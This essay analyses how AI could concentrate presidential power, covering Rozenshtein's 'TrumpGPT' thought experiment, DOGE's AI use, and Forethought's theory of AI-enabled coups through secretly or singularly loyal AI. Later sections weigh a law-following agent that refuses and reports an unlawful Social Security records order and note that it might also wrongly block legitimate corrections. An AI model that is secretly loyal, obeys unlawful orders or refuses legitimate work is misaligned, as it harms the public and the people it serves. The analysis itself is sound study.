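Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. In a lecture at the University of Toledo on 23 October 2025, he described five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four of them, from emergency powers to automated law enforcement, would extend what a president can do, and the fifth would give the president much closer control over how the executive branch carries it out.

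Rozenshtein started with Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks this limit on presidential control has always been more practical than constitutional. Even an energetic president can follow only 20 or 30 issues closely, while nearly three million employees deal with everything else. Some resist what the president wants, and others don't know what it is.

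Rozenshtein proposed that a model could fill the gap. Its developers would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, probably giving more weight to recent ones. He called the model "TrumpGPT".

Suppose career staff at the EPA draft a rule on permits for building on wetlands, a subject the president has never thought about. They must submit the draft to the model before it can go any further. The model compares it with what the president has said about energy and property and recommends loosening it. The staff revise the draft, and the model approves it. From time to time, a White House aide shows the president a sample of such decisions, and the developers use the president's corrections to adjust the model. The wetlands rule then follows the model's estimate of what the president would want, and the same method could be applied to every other subject.

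Unlike the scenarios feared by Salvaggio and by Schneier and Sanders, this version doesn't require anyone to lose their job. Officials still write the memos, but they can no longer settle small matters themselves. Rozenshtein also described a stronger version, in which models decide individual cases such as asylum applications. Someone in the White House could then tune the model to reject or accept nearly everyone.

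In a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, published as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn preferences as changeable as Trump's. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. His example was a military strike on a boat that September, part of the campaign over drug smuggling from Venezuela. A commander had ordered a second strike, and Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted it. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have approved of the second strike if it caused no bad publicity. Their disagreement about what Trump wanted, even after Trump had stated his view, lends some support to Goldsmith's point.

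Rozenshtein answered that the model would be least useful in such prominent cases, because the president's closest aides already watch those cases. It would matter more, he said, in obscure offices where nobody tries to work out what the president would want. It also wouldn't have to be perfect, only more faithful to the president than the officials it replaced. Goldsmith also objected that officials learn things from one another while they argue over a decision, including facts the president never knew. Rozenshtein said it was an empirical question whether government would still need that exchange.

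Goldsmith was very sceptical that the federal government could build such a system within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it couldn't build one at the scale of the thought experiment. Rozenshtein expected such systems to appear first in separate, repetitive jobs like scoring asylum claims. He made the more modest claim that even "a 10 percent more powerful executive" should worry people who study presidential power.

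The law is also an obstacle, because Congress often gives a decision to a named official, such as the head of the EPA, who has to justify a rule with evidence and reasons that a court can review. A model's prediction that the president would prefer the rule is not such a reason. An agency could have a second model write a better reason, but a judge could still test it.

### What DOGE's emails do and don't support

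Rozenshtein called his DOGE example "real, not hypothetical". He said DOGE had used Meta's Llama 2 to sort replies to the "Fork in the Road" resignation offer, and had then used AI to judge from the "five things" replies whether employees' work was mission-critical. He argued that if AI could do that, it could also assess loyalty or dissent.

Wired did report the use of Llama 2 on the resignation replies. The second claim goes beyond the evidence because it presents a plan as fact. NBC Bay Area reported the plan in advance, and Musk denied it.

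Rozenshtein was more careful when he spoke to Goldsmith six weeks after the lecture. He said that DOGE had been feeding the emails to Llama 2, or was in the process of doing so, and added, "I don't know how far they got." He described the whole effort as "very abortive". He still confused two sets of emails, since Wired's report about Llama 2 concerned the emails about the resignation offer.

The mistake doesn't refute his argument, because language models can easily sort messages by tone, but it removes the evidence that DOGE had begun to do so. The allegation that Musk's team was monitoring EPA staff for hostility to Trump is closer to his point about loyalty, but nobody has confirmed it. *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025) also covered that allegation.

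SweetREX, the tool for finding regulations to delete, would have been a better example. Nobody had trained its model on the president's preferences, but its criteria came partly from one of Trump's executive orders, so it applied a version of those preferences to decisions far too small for him to notice. It also shows how much human work can remain, since HUD's lawyers still had to review the results.

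Goldsmith saw a different resemblance in how DOGE, a White House body, went into agencies and extracted information that the White House could then use to give them orders. People did most of that work, but AI could do more of it. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) likewise argues that the greater change will come from information moving up to the president. He imagines AI agents that read government data and advise the president directly. He doesn't discuss DOGE, but it spent more time obtaining agencies' data than sending out the president's opinions.

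### The argument they share

With the differences set aside, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A president can govern only through a large number of officials, who interpret orders and can delay, refuse or report them.
2. This dependence helps to prevent unlawful uses of power, especially before courts or Congress can act.
3. AI, or the belief that AI can do officials' work, makes it easier to remove those officials or to take decisions away from them.
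4. Whoever controls an AI system's instructions can change its behaviour everywhere at once, and the system will not refuse or report an order unless someone has designed it to.
5. Courts, Congress and the design of the systems will not change fast enough to make up for the lost resistance.

The conclusion is that if the government adopts AI in this way, a president and a few people around the president will be able to use the government's powers unlawfully with much less risk of being stopped.

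Several of these steps can hold even if AI is mediocre. Salvaggio thinks leaders can use bad software to remove officials because they will pretend that it works. Schneier and Sanders, like Rozenshtein, think working software is more dangerous because leaders can rely on it. The claim about how fast other institutions will adapt is the weakest, because it is a political prediction and none of the three pieces argues for it at length. Rozenshtein comes closest, pointing out that a president can veto limits on presidential power and that both parties like that power when they hold it.

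The four writers came to this view from different backgrounds. Salvaggio describes himself as a blend of hacker, researcher, designer and media artist, and he is hostile to the part of the AI safety field that worries about human extinction. He thinks its warnings persuaded politicians that only Silicon Valley could control a dangerous technology. Schneier works on computer security, and Sanders is a data scientist. Rozenshtein calls himself an AI enthusiast and says his argument requires no superintelligence. He has since moved closer to AI safety researchers, writing *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) with Christoph Winter and Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee. The concern therefore isn't confined to one field or to future machines, but the four writers were reading the same news stories about DOGE, so their agreement doesn't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

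### The case for officials who obey

Musk gave the main reply on 11 February 2025, in what Semafor's *Musk defends government overhaul in Oval Office as Trump expands DOGE's powers* called his debut appearance in the Oval Office. If the bureaucracy is in charge, he asked, "what meaning does democracy actually have?" In Rev's transcript, *Trump and Musk on Federal Workforce*, he called the bureaucracy an "unelected, fourth unconstitutional branch of government" and said DOGE would repair the "feedback loop" between voters and the government. He said the public had voted for major reform and was going to get it.

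Musk overstated the mandate, since Trump won slightly less than half of the popular vote, but the principle doesn't depend on the margin. If voters elect a president who promises to cut foreign aid, and officials who like foreign aid quietly block the cuts, the voters have a legitimate complaint, and they can't vote the officials out.

The Supreme Court has since endorsed much of the constitutional theory behind this view. On 29 June 2026, it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving one of the reasons Congress had required. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on Alexander Hamilton's argument from the 1780s that people who share executive power can blame each other, whereas with a single president the public knows whom to hold responsible. On this reasoning, officials must answer to the president so that the public can hold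 the president accountable for what they do.

Roberts was writing about commissioners who lead an agency, and left the rule's outer limits for later cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, calling the old hope that neutral experts would run such agencies "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

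None of the justices was defending DOGE or AI, but Rozenshtein had described where such reasoning could lead in a lecture eight months before the ruling. If government is democratic because the only official whom the whole nation elects controls it, a model that applies that official's preferences to millions of decisions should make it even more democratic. He calls this the theory's "absurd, yet logical, conclusion". A supporter of the theory could accept the logic but disagree that the conclusion is absurd.

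Officials also resist changes that wouldn't threaten anyone's rights, such as moving a report out of a spreadsheet. Brookings describes "fiefdoms" inside agencies, where staff refuse to allow new technology in a process without explaining why, even if it would spare people tedious work or improve a public service.

AI might also be fairer than officials. Two asylum seekers with nearly identical stories can get opposite results because different judges heard their cases, while a model can apply one standard to both. Rozenshtein acknowledged that automated enforcement could treat similar cases more consistently than people do and might be more accurate.

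Goldsmith replied to Rozenshtein that presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control the bureaucracy, and that the president is elected while the bureaucracy isn't. When Rozenshtein compared the question to whether people like dictatorship, Goldsmith asked, "Why dictatorship?" He thought that if the AI has to obey the law and voters choose the president, the dispute was really about whether people like the unitary executive.

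### When resistance protects the law

The reply is strong when an official obstructs a lawful policy, but it fails when an order is unlawful, because elected officials also made the laws. Congress passed the Privacy Act, for example, and a president signed it. Jeremiah Schofield refused to record living immigrants as dead at the Social Security Administration after the agency's lawyers told him that the entries would be illegal, so he wasn't putting his own politics ahead of the voters' choice.

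Musk said that in a democracy the president, the Senate and the House should decide what happens, rather than the bureaucracy. But Congress had approved the money for many of the grants and aid programmes that DOGE cut, so an official who insisted on paying them could claim to be carrying out the will of elected representatives. When a reporter asked Trump the same day whether the cuts would need a vote in Congress, he said that he didn't really know.

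A person can support strong presidential control and still believe this. Saikrishna Prakash, a leading defender of the unitary executive, has also warned about presidential lawlessness. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) finds these positions hard to reconcile, but the unitary executive theory concerns who commands the executive branch, while the warning concerns what that person may order it to do.

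Goldsmith's condition that the AI obey the law would address much of the concern if anyone could guarantee that it would. Rozenshtein replied that the condition was "doing a lot of work". Researchers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but they don't yet know how to make one reliably recognise an unlawful order, and Congress would have to require it. Lawyers often disagree about what the law permits, and a president's own lawyers might write the test for whether an order is lawful.

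Officials often don't know at the time whether an order is lawful. Courts took more than a year to rule that the humanities cancellations and OPM's sharing of data with DOGE were unlawful. Delay gives courts time to rule, but officials can also use it against policies that turn out to be legal. O'Keefe and his co-authors concede that reasonable people disagree about how much delay is right. A sensible test is whether the action can be undone, so the case for delay is stronger for a request to copy a database than for a spending cut.

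Consistency also has drawbacks. Human examiners make different mistakes, so an applicant rejected unfairly by one may win before another, and the different outcomes can reveal a problem. A badly written prompt produces the same mistake in every case, so there is no such difference to notice. Rozenshtein adds that Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations. A system that consistently punished them would be much more severe than Congress intended.

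The argument from accountability has its own problem when a model stands in for the president. Hamilton wanted the public to know whom to blame. If TrumpGPT loosens a wetlands rule, the staff can say they followed the model, and the president can truthfully say no one asked him. Something similar happened with the humanities grants, where the judge criticised the government for blaming the AI for its recommendations.

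Control could also pass from the president to aides. A president who needed the model would have little time to check its decisions, so the real influence would lie with the aides who choose the training data, write the prompts and pick which decisions to show the president. Like career officials, these aides are unelected, but there would be far fewer of them.

The remaining disagreement is about democracy, and facts about AI can't settle it. Supporters of the unitary executive think the people express their will mainly by choosing a president. Rozenshtein described a rival view that the president, Congress and a lasting civil service together reflect that will better than any one of them could. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners Trump had dismissed, said it was vital for the Supreme Court to preserve the Federal Trade Commission's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme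 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Rozenshtein suggested to Goldsmith that people who can't settle the theory try a practical test: imagine the same power in the hands of a president from the other party. That should trouble supporters of both parties, because whoever builds such a system will hand it to a successor. He asked defenders of strong presidential control to consider whether bureaucratic friction, including professional independence and expert dissent, might be "a feature, not a bug".

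## How far DOGE fits the theory of loyal AI replacing officials

The writers who warned about DOGE argued from news events to a general danger. Researchers in AI safety, who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, reached a similar worry by asking what a leader could do with AI far more capable than anything DOGE had. They worked out what would have to be true for software to replace the people a leader depends on.

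### Three ways AI could help a few people seize power

The fullest statement of the theory is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published in April 2025, while DOGE was at its busiest. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to take over a country, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and public administration. It treats such systems as likely enough to prepare for and describes three ways they would raise the risk of a coup.

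Exclusive access means that a few people control much better AI than anyone else has, and can use it to outplan or hack their opponents. Secret loyalty means that an AI system appears to serve a government or an army but really works for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group, ahead of the law or the institution it works in.

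Singular loyalty is the part of the theory closest to the worry about DOGE, because it concerns the officials and soldiers who carry out a leader's orders. Even dictators depend on these people, who can refuse to obey. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems whose loyalty the leader would not have to earn or keep.

They don't expect this to happen by default, because there would be strong pressure for government AI to follow the law. But a head of state benefits from obedient systems even without planning to seize power, and already has the authority to push for them. A government might also deploy AI in a hurry, with little scrutiny, during a war or a pandemic.

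Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. Suppose developers train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the system will sometimes carry out an illegal order. Even a system that always put the law first would have to know what the law required, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about that. It might also rely on the president's staff for facts, and they could lie.

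In one of the report's short scenarios, a popular president announces a plan to deploy AI throughout the government and demands that the AI prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on legality. The press protests and some officials resign, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI anyway, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

The scenario ends there, before any coup, but Davidson and colleagues also describe what a president could do with such a workforce. Governments use many of their legal powers sparingly because they lack the staff. A tax agency that can audit only a small fraction of returns could use cheap AI labour to audit every donor to the opposition. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI replacing the staff of bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

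One of their historical examples of officials refusing an order is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Richard Nixon tried to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and then his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. Nixon got his way, much as the White House did in 2025 when it replaced the acting commissioner of Social Security. But he had to ask three people, and the uproar over the departures helped to end his presidency. Obedient AI would have carried out the order the first time, without any resignations.

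### Why perfect obedience makes the problem worse

Much AI safety research is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned system might pursue its own goals and even seize power for itself, so researchers usually regard an AI that does what people want as a success. In the theory of singular loyalty, such an AI is dangerous because the person giving it orders may want something unlawful.

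Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Davidson replied that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to let it control an army, but one who wrongly believed it was aligned could still use it to stage a coup, and might then lose power to it. He concluded that solving alignment would increase the risk of a coup mainly if people knew it had been solved, because cautious leaders would then have less reason to hold back.

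Unreliable AI also offers some protection, because an agency that has to check a model's output must employ people who understand the work, and those people can notice an improper instruction. Sahil Lavingia's DOGE program for sorting Veterans Affairs contracts, for example, made so many mistakes that he warned against acting on its output unchecked. A model that made no such mistakes would give the agency less reason to keep anyone who could object to how its leaders used the model.

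### Executive coups and slower routes to the same place

An executive coup usually takes years, unlike a military coup, in which officers seize key buildings and persuade the rest of the army that they have already won. The head of government fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to gather power in the executive, often with no single moment when democracy clearly ends. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told AXRP that many commentators saw the same kind of erosion in the United States, even before considering AI.

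He thinks such a leader would get better political advice by having much better AI than the opposition, and would also need fewer supporters. Today, someone dismantling checks on power has to hold a coalition together by giving its members justifications they can accept and avoiding actions that would drive them away. A leader with enough loyal AI could do without those members.

Davidson also expects a president to act mostly in the open. The head of a company who built secretly loyal AI would have to hide it from auditors and employees for years, but a president can claim that AI in the executive branch should obey the president. Filan pointed out that the unitary executive theory gives this claim some support. Davidson thought that an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the Constitution's intent, but he wasn't confident that its text ruled one out.

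When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He gives about the same probability to AI itself taking over, so the figure mainly shows how seriously he takes the risk.

Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report, gives a broader account in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She expects deliberate power grabs to combine with slower changes. AI could make a few companies so rich that governments depend more on them than on ordinary taxpayers for revenue. AI could also make it harder for people to understand what is happening and organise against it.

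In her main scenario, an invented company called Apex AI gains three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI development. The council relies on Apex's systems for advice, and the company's executives gradually steer the council's decisions through thousands of small recommendations. The president loses power to a supplier, a possibility Schneier and Sanders had raised about the companies behind government AI.

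Hadshar doesn't think any of this is inevitable, because AI might turn out less capable than she fears, competition might spread good AI widely, and people who stand to lose power will fight to keep it. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power but not extreme ones. She also described a scenario in which a head of state arranges for government and military AI to be trained to be personally loyal, and can later cancel an election because few of the people who might have objected still have jobs.

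### Who connected the theory to DOGE

The Forethought report, Davidson's AXRP interview and Hadshar's article never name DOGE. Hadshar says she made up her scenario without "particular real-world actors in mind". The Forethought report also treats all three of its risk factors as requiring AI far beyond that of April 2025, so DOGE's tools would have been an odd example to include.

They may also have had tactical reasons. Davidson told AXRP that talk of coups can sound like an accusation against particular people, and that "checks and balances" or "rule of law" often describes the concern more usefully. Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, also recommends less adversarial language, partly because loud warnings could provoke a scramble for power.

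The Forethought report does not discuss DOGE. It is therefore wrong to cite the report as a judgement on DOGE, or to treat DOGE as part of its evidence. Other writers did make the connection. Salvaggio, and Schneier and Sanders, had warned about DOGE and AI two months before the report appeared, and Rozenshtein used DOGE as an example that October. The comparison below applies the report's theory to DOGE.

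### The comparison, condition by condition

| Condition | In the theory | In the DOGE episode | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do officials' work | AI outperforms the best human experts, including at public administration | Models sorted documents and drafted text; people made and carried out the decisions | Poor |
| AI is loyal to one leader | Developers build it to put the leader's orders first | DOGE used ordinary models and wrote the prompts; its most loyal agents were people | Poor for the models, partial for the prompts |
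| Officials lose their place | Loyal AI takes over their jobs | Agencies lost about 258,000 employees, and leaders overrode or replaced several who objected | Strong on removal, poor on replacement |
| Checks are too slow | A leader acts before courts or Congress can respond | Judges took between eleven days and five months to cut off access to major systems | Strong, with little help from AI |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary for an openly loyal system, essential for a secretly loyal one | Trump announced DOGE publicly, but its teams hid or failed to record much of what they did | Partial |

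The models DOGE used had no loyalty to Trump. ChatGPT would have answered Justin Fox's question about humanities grants for anyone who typed it. This makes little difference with a tool that only returns a yes or a no, because whoever writes the prompt gets the answers. Loyalty matters more for an AI agent that works for hours without supervision. If its orders turn out to conflict with a statute halfway through a task, its training will strongly influence which one it follows.

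DOGE's teams relied instead on people who shared their aims or took direction from their leaders, such as Tom Krause at Treasury and Leland Dudek at Social Security, who each replaced an official who had resisted. Appointing loyal people is an old way to get around resistance, but it has drawbacks that a president with loyal AI would avoid, according to the theory. Each person has to be found, appointed and kept loyal, and can later testify, as Fox and his colleague Nathan Cavanaugh did.

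The officials also left before any software could do their jobs. In the theory, AI takes over the officials' work, so the president gets the work done without their resistance. Without capable AI, a president who dismisses thousands of tax officials is left with a tax agency that is less able to collect money or harass opponents. DOGE's cuts weakened one of the checks on the president, but they also reduced what the president could get the government to do.

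DOGE's clearest effects came from stopping things, partly because a few people with the right permissions can block a payment, cancel a grant or lock employees out of their email. Running a benefits programme or prosecuting a case takes many people over a long time. DOGE's record therefore supports the claim that a small group can halt much of an agency's work, but it is weak evidence that such a group could run the agency.

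The false death records at Social Security are a partial exception, because officials used them to pressure thousands of people. Very few people had to cooperate, since existing software spread the entries automatically, without any AI. A government already needs only a small staff to act against many people wherever older software connects its records to their daily lives.

### Take the AI away, and how much changes?

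A sceptic could argue that very little of the episode depended on AI. Krause would still have got his post at Treasury, and the White House would still have put Dudek in charge of Social Security. The engineers accused of blocking aid payments at USAID would have needed the same accounts and ticked the same boxes. Fox and Cavanaugh would probably have cancelled most of the humanities grants anyway.

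AI mattered more at Veterans Affairs and the housing department, where it sped up very large reviews. But people still made the final decisions, and DOGE relied mainly on appointments, dismissals and passwords rather than AI.

On this view, the episode is mainly about a president's power over personnel and about who can open an account on a government computer. Focusing on AI could even do harm by drawing attention away from ordinary protections that failed. The objection is right as a description of 2025, because DOGE is not an example of AI replacing the civil service.

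Those who see DOGE as a warning can accept all this and still reply that the motive and the method existed before the technology was good enough. DOGE's staff tried to move faster than officials who might object, or to bypass them, and Thomas Shedd at the General Services Administration already wanted AI coding agents in every agency. If leaders behave like this with poor software, better software would give them more ways to do it.

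An AI agent can't change a payment or a personnel record without an account with permission to do so. A chief information officer who can give a newcomer access to an agency's systems against the advice of its security staff can do the same for an agent. The disputes over passwords in 2025 were therefore also about who could later connect AI to those systems. Linking agencies' records would make an agent with access more useful.

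The argument that DOGE fits the theory is weaker on motive than on method. Someone can want to cut spending quickly, or be impatient with officials, without wanting to escape the law. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, though they think the most plausible cases begin with someone who wants much less. What is known about DOGE's AI tools isn't enough to tell whether it was an early step of that kind or a cost-cutting campaign that ran for a while and closed.

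The reply could also make every aggressive use of presidential power look like a rehearsal for an AI-enabled coup. A fair test would be how agencies use more capable AI agents. DOGE will have been a poor guide to the future if agencies adopt these agents but leave decisions with officials who can refuse unlawful orders. It will look much more like a first attempt at replacing officials if the agents take over decisions and the officials leave.

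### What AI agents can do now

DOGE mostly used its models to produce a label and a short reason for each document, leaving everything else to people. AI agents in late 2026 can do much more of the job. They can read long documents in full, search databases, use ordinary office software, write programs and test their own work. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers can run many agents together.

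A team of such agents with access to the Veterans Affairs contracts could read each one in full, look up its price in the public spending database, and find other contracts that depended on it. The team could then draft a cancellation letter with reasons specific to that contract and, with the right account, send it.

The sceptic's point that the AI was weak holds for the tools of 2025, but it is a poor reason to expect the same limits now. Agents still make mistakes and lack knowledge that experienced employees have never written down. For much routine paperwork, however, the main obstacles to handing decisions to AI are legal and organisational.

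So far those obstacles have mostly held. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. They saw no lack of interest or effort, and suggested that the cause might be the technology's limits or the government's slowness. None of them opposes all use of AI in government, and some want a great deal of it.

### Four risks if AI does take over the work

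O'Keefe and colleagues describe AI as a centralising technology because a government can control data centres and trained models more easily than the skills and loyalties of millions of people. They identify four risks to the rule of law. DOGE's staff had found ways to do something similar in each case without AI, though usually with more difficulty.

The risk closest to the theory of singular loyalty is that AI would resist unlawful orders less than officials do. An official may refuse such an order because employment law protects the refusal, because a later president's prosecutors might bring charges for obeying, or because the official thinks the order is wrong. None of these reasons applies to AI unless its developers or the law supply a substitute. When Jeremiah Schofield refused to record living immigrants as dead, Social Security's leaders had to find another office to do it, which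 they wouldn't have needed to do with obedient AI.

AI might also expose fewer scandals than human employees do. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that its designers would build it to protect government secrets, and that officials might then give it their most controversial work. Losing such disclosures could matter more than losing the refusals, because employees such as Schofield and Charles Borges supplied much of the evidence about DOGE. An AI system would leave logs, perhaps more complete than anyone's memory, but someone outside the agency would have to know about them and be able to obtain them.

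Speed is the risk that would strain the courts most. AI agents could act together across an agency before a judge could issue an order, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which is hard to get from the federal government. Even the fastest order against DOGE, at Treasury, came days after its team got access. Agents could copy a database or send thousands of termination letters in far less time.

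Finally, it might be hard to prove that the government was responsible for an AI agent's actions, because the agent can act online without revealing whom it works for. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a rival politician. DOGE blurred responsibility more simply when Fox sent termination letters in the acting chair's name, but the plaintiffs could later question Fox under oath.

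These four risks don't require the superhuman AI described in the Forethought report. O'Keefe and colleagues think that existing AI systems or ones under development could cause many of them, whereas Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI would have to improve enormously before it could notably increase the risk of a coup. The two views are compatible, because helping a president evade a court order or keep a scandal quiet requires much less capable AI than replacing everyone whose support the president needs to stay in power.

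## Proposed limits on government AI and access to data

Courts and auditors mostly acted after DOGE's teams had entered federal data systems, and AI agents would leave even less time to intervene. Most of the proposed safeguards therefore aim to prevent misuse or ensure that someone outside the agency learns of it quickly. A few are government policy, but most are only proposals.

### Rewriting the Privacy Act

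Treasury defended DOGE's access partly by citing the Privacy Act's exception for an agency's own employees who need a record to do their jobs. Because Trump had told DOGE to improve software across the government, its members could claim to need access to almost any system. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, began collecting ideas for reform in March 2025. In February 2026 she released a 68-page staff report that she said could be a blueprint for both parties, according to GovExec's *Lawmaker pitches blueprint for post-DOGE privacy overhaul* (2026).

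*Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, proposes abolishing that exception and the one for "routine uses", through which agencies share records with each other. An agency could then use personal records only for purposes Congress had written into law, and an executive order or agency notice would no longer be enough.

A DOGE staff member at Treasury had emailed a spreadsheet of names and payment amounts to two officials at the General Services Administration (GSA). Treasury also relied on the routine use exception to defend sharing data outside the department, citing a routine use about improper payments it had published in 2020. In March 2025 Trump told agencies to add a similar routine use to their own notices so that they could send records to Treasury to find fraud.

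But agencies also use these exceptions for good reasons, such as letting a clerk open a claimant's file or calling in outside experts after a data breach. Congress would have to write every legitimate use into law and keep the list up to date, yet it has not changed the Act's basic structure in more than 50 years.

Trahan's staff also want the Privacy Act itself to let judges stop a disclosure. The plaintiffs in the DOGE cases had to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the unions' Treasury case failed because it did not meet that Act's requirements. Under the proposal, a judge could also order an agency to delete copied data or an AI model trained on it. Victims, who can currently recover only proven financial losses, could also claim damages for distress, as a 2025 bill by Senator Ron Wyden would allow.

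These proposals would not help people who lack standing to sue. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need an injury similar to one that courts have traditionally recognised, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. The Fourth Circuit doubted that DOGE's access to records caused such an injury. Congress can't remove this limit by statute because it comes from the Constitution, and Trahan's office concedes that the outcome of any such suit is uncertain. Her staff also propose raising the criminal penalties, now a fine of up to $5,000, but acknowledge that a president could pardon the officials involved.

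Trahan aimed her proposals at the Congress that meets in January 2027. She does not appear to have introduced a bill based on them yet.

### Narrower access, safer logs and a second approval

At Social Security, Michael Russo demanded full access for one engineer. Trahan's office recommends purpose-based access, under which the engineer would apply to work on a particular task that Congress had authorised, such as finding benefits still going to dead people. Approval would unlock only the records needed for that task, and the system would record who approved the request and why. Access would end if the legal authority for the task expired. These limits would be weak if tasks were defined too broadly, because "preventing fraud" could cover nearly every record the agency holds.

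Some searches for fraud don't require pooling names. The Agriculture Department runs a system that finds people receiving food benefits in two states at once. Each state converts a person's name, Social Security number and date of birth into a scrambled code, and the same details always produce the same code. The system looks for matching codes and never stores the details behind them. It began in February 2024, and 11 states had joined by late 2025. It can run only the search it was designed for, which protects privacy but means investigators couldn't use it to check a new suspicion.

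Logs also need protection from the administrators whose actions they record. Trahan's staff propose automatically sending copies of the logs for high-risk data to a repository run by Congress. An administrator could still tamper with the agency's own logs or stop the transfers, but could not reach the copies already sent, and a sudden gap in the transfers would be a warning.

The budget office has required agencies to keep detailed logs since 2021, but agencies only have to share them, on request, with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, both of which answer to the president. Trahan's office thinks it would be trivial to filter out classified or privileged material before sending logs to Congress. That may be true technically, but the executive branch would presumably do the filtering, and it could claim privilege broadly to withhold important entries.

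Requiring two officials to approve risky access would help only if they were independent of each other. Russo and Aram Moghaddassi both approved copying the Social Security database to the cloud, but they were both DOGE associates. The rule would have worked better if the second approval had to come from the agency's security staff, who had warned against the plan. Nobody could have entered thousands of false deaths so quickly if Jeremiah Schofield's office had needed to approve them. But a president who can replace the second official can still get the approval, as happened when the White House put Leland Dudek in charge of the agency.

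### Tests, human review and public records of AI use

The White House budget office set out its main rules on agencies' use of AI in Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memo replaced Biden-era rules and came after DOGE staff had begun using AI to sort contracts and humanities grants. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also ensure that people can intervene and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

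These rules address several of DOGE's failures, but agencies have many ways to avoid them. Veterans Affairs could argue that its contract tool was never high-impact because employees made the final decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements for a particular system. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the housing department's inventory omits its deregulation tool, SweetREX, which it may or may not have deployed. The rules are also the president's policy, so the budget office can rewrite them. In October 2026, there was still no federal procurement rule on using AI to judge companies' bids for contracts, a closely related use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

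A test has to cover the whole program, not just the model. The worst faults in the Veterans Affairs tool came from its prompt and from truncating the contract text, so testing the model alone would have missed them. The agency also needs a sample of documents for which its experts have already agreed on the right answers. Preparing this sample takes some of the expert time that the tool was supposed to save.

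A rule could require a person to approve each result, but Rozenshtein warns that the approval could become "mere rubber-stamping". An agency could test for this by adding known errors to the results that reviewers check and counting how many they catch, much as airport security tests its screeners with images of fake weapons. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the humanities endowment, could see that many of the reasons for cancelling grants made no sense, but he left the decision to DOGE.

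### An unlawful order, step by step

Tests and reviews are useful when officials want an AI tool to work properly, but they are little use when officials give it unlawful instructions. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and their co-authors proposed that developers build AI agents to refuse to break the law, even for the person in charge. They call agents that are loyal to that person but not bound by law "AI henchmen".

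Suppose Social Security had used such an agent to update the Numident, its master file, and an official had told it to enter a date of death for each of the 6,231 living immigrants on Homeland Security's list.

1. The agent works out what the change would do, including its effects outside the agency.
2. It checks the facts. It finds no death certificates or reports from relatives, and some of the people have recent wages.
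3. It checks the law. The Privacy Act requires accurate records when an agency makes decisions about people's benefits, and these entries would be false.
4. It refuses to enter the dates, gives its reasons, and offers to process any death for which the official can supply evidence.
5. It reports the request to someone the official doesn't control.

The official might then ask the agent to import the same dates as a file called "confirmed deaths". The agent could catch this only by asking where the file came from or remembering the earlier request. The official could also use an ordinary program that adds dates in bulk without checking anything. Similarly, in the real case, Scott Coulter had another office make the entries after Schofield refused. A refusal therefore protects people only if nobody can make the same change another way.

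The agent might also refuse legitimate requests. Social Security had no death certificates for many people in its files who would have been over about 115, but their age was strong evidence that they had died. An agent that insisted on a certificate would have blocked a reasonable correction to their records.

### Who decides what the law is

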